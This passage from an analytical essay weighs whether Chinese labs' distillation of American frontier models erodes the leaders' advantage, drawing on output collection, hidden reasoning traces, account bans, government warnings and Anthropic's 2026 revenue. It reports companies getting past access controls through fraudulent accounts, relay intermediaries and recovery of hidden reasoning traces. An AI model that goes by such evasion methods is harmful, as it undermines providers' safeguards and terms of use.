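If this is right, expert data can be essential for reaching the frontier and still be a poor moat, because competitors can capture some of its value by training on the model's answers. The popular argument is wrong to infer from this weak protection that the data has no value.

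A competitor could also buy the data directly. The Zyphra author points out that China has plenty of capable experts, but doesn't claim to know how large the Chinese data industry is. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes data supply as a low-margin business that is easy to enter, and predicts that Chinese firms will meet any demand for data.

DeepSeek's record shows that developers need little routine labelling when answers are easy to check, but it provides little evidence about the value of expert data.

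### Catching up and overtaking

Invention is the only one of Epoch AI's three routes that can take a developer past the leader. Suppose an American company releases a model in January, and a rival spends one month collecting its outputs and three months training on them. In May, the rival may have a model as good as the January release, but the American company has had four more months to improve its own.

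The limit isn't absolute. Reinforcement learning can take a student model beyond its teacher, and a company that has nearly caught up needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead. But neither DeepSeek nor any other developer of open models has yet led the frontier overall.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by a fairly steady number of months, as one would expect if Chinese developers depended on learning from each new American model, since they would then speed up when the leaders did. Epoch AI instead attributes the steady lag to a gap in computing that hasn't changed much either. Both explanations predict a steady lag while the leaders keep going at full speed. But if the leaders slowed down, followers that depend on them would slow down too, while followers limited mainly by their own computing would catch up. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer think people should ask how the lag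 would change if American companies slowed down, rather than how many months it is now.

Future progress may favour the leaders more than past progress did. As AI systems do more of the research, a company with more chips can run more AI researchers, and Parrack expects computing power to translate increasingly into faster research. Anthropic's plans depend on something similar. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, Zvi Mowshowitz identifies AI that improves its successors as Anthropic's core business plan. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, which suggests that the company doesn't regard its present lead as lasting protection.

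### Attempts to protect the lead

Hiding reasoning traces is probably the most useful of the ways frontier developers have tried to make their models harder to copy. Lambert says the data would be very hard to train on without the traces. But Anthropic says DeepSeek found a way to obtain Claude's full traces, so the protection is imperfect.

Terms of use are a weaker moat, and they restrain an American start-up more than a company in Hangzhou. Sequoia Capital describes an odd result in which Chinese companies allegedly extract abilities from American models without permission and release open models, which American developers then learn from lawfully. Sequoia invests in AI companies and so has an interest in easier access, but the incentive it describes is real.

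Anthropic also restricts who can use Claude. SCSP counts roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February and June 2026 disclosures. Intermediaries called transfer stations relay requests to American companies and conceal who sent them. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day.

These restrictions had not stopped the collection by the summer. Anthropic's June disclosure attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, and its September report attributed 151 million to Alibaba from May to July. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the counts provide no evidence that closing accounts reduced the total.

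A developer can go further by delaying its strongest model or selling it only to selected customers. This would keep rivals from training on its outputs, but Interconnected expects the setback to be temporary and to be worst for independent companies that lack a large technology firm's own data. It would also make the developer's lead look smaller to customers, even if the real lead grew, because rivals would be competing with an older model.

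In 2026 the American government mostly issued warnings about distillation, in the White House memorandum and State Department cable in April and the three agencies' advisory in September. China's commerce ministry said Washington had also frequently threatened sanctions over the practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called this an attempt to preserve an American monopoly on computing and data, and said the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments.

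Stricter rules would affect American companies too. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of future rules that could require tighter access controls, restrict service to customers linked to China and limit which models it may deploy. All of these would shrink its market.

There is some evidence that the gap has widened, but little that these measures caused it. SCSP reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 163 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5 points. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, while a reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 162, a gap of 12 points. Epoch AI revises its index, so scores from different dates aren't strictly comparable. The best American models were also improving unusually fast, which would widen the gap in points even if Chinese companies had kept full access to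 them. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro less than two months after the September advisory, too soon to judge the advisory's effect.

### Customers and revenue

If being a few months ahead were worth little, customers would probably leave for cheaper models, and some have considered it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) quoted Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were just as good. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (July 2026) reported that American developers have also begun building products on Chinese open models.

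Usage data gives limited support to the same conclusion. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, are Chinese. But Epoch AI notes that most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter, so the rankings overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market.

Anthropic's revenue nevertheless grew 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). The company was profitable on an adjusted basis, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026), and Mowshowitz puts its adjusted operating margin at 11%.

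Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that this was $10 billion more than a month earlier, and that 11,900 customers were paying over $100,000 a year. The run rate therefore rose about 14% in October. Growth of 45% a quarter is about 13% a month, so growth had not slowed.

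These results contradict the prediction that near-frontier open models would quickly destroy the leaders' business. Open models may still have lowered Anthropic's prices or slowed its growth. The results also come from one company, which was unusually strong in business software.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, attributes the company's position to its customers' switching costs. It puts the coding agent Claude Code's share of the enterprise coding market at 54% and says that companies have built it into the systems they use to test, release and audit software. PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to 12 months, but the cost of replacing such a tool doesn't decline in the same way. DeepSeek can match some of the benchmark scores without offering the same integration and support.

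Mowshowitz's account of the third quarter suggests that customers are less firmly attached than that. He considers 45% disappointing by Anthropic's standards, and attributes the slowdown partly to dissatisfaction with several Claude Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, Anthropic suffered much more from another frontier developer's better model than from open models that were cheaper but somewhat worse. Many customers therefore still seem willing to pay for a lead of a few months.

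Having many customers may also help a company train better models. DeepSeek based some of V4.1-Flash's training tasks on real use of its models. Records of people doing real work are harder to invent than mathematics problems, and a company with thousands of large customers sees far more such work. How much of that data it can use depends on its contracts, because businesses often forbid training on their data. DeepSeek's use of such data suggests that it is valuable, but can't show how large an advantage it gives the American companies.

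Ben Thompson had concluded from R1 that others could replicate everything OpenAI had. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026), he argues that the leading companies will still be fine and that the United States should encourage open models of its own. His views on replication and survival are compatible, because customers may pay for the newest model even when they know that others will reproduce it within a year.

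But the leaders have to keep earning that premium. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). The company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is over $100 billion a year, more than its current revenue run rate. Cheap models a few months behind could therefore cause Anthropic serious trouble by forcing it to lower its prices, even if it kept most of its customers.
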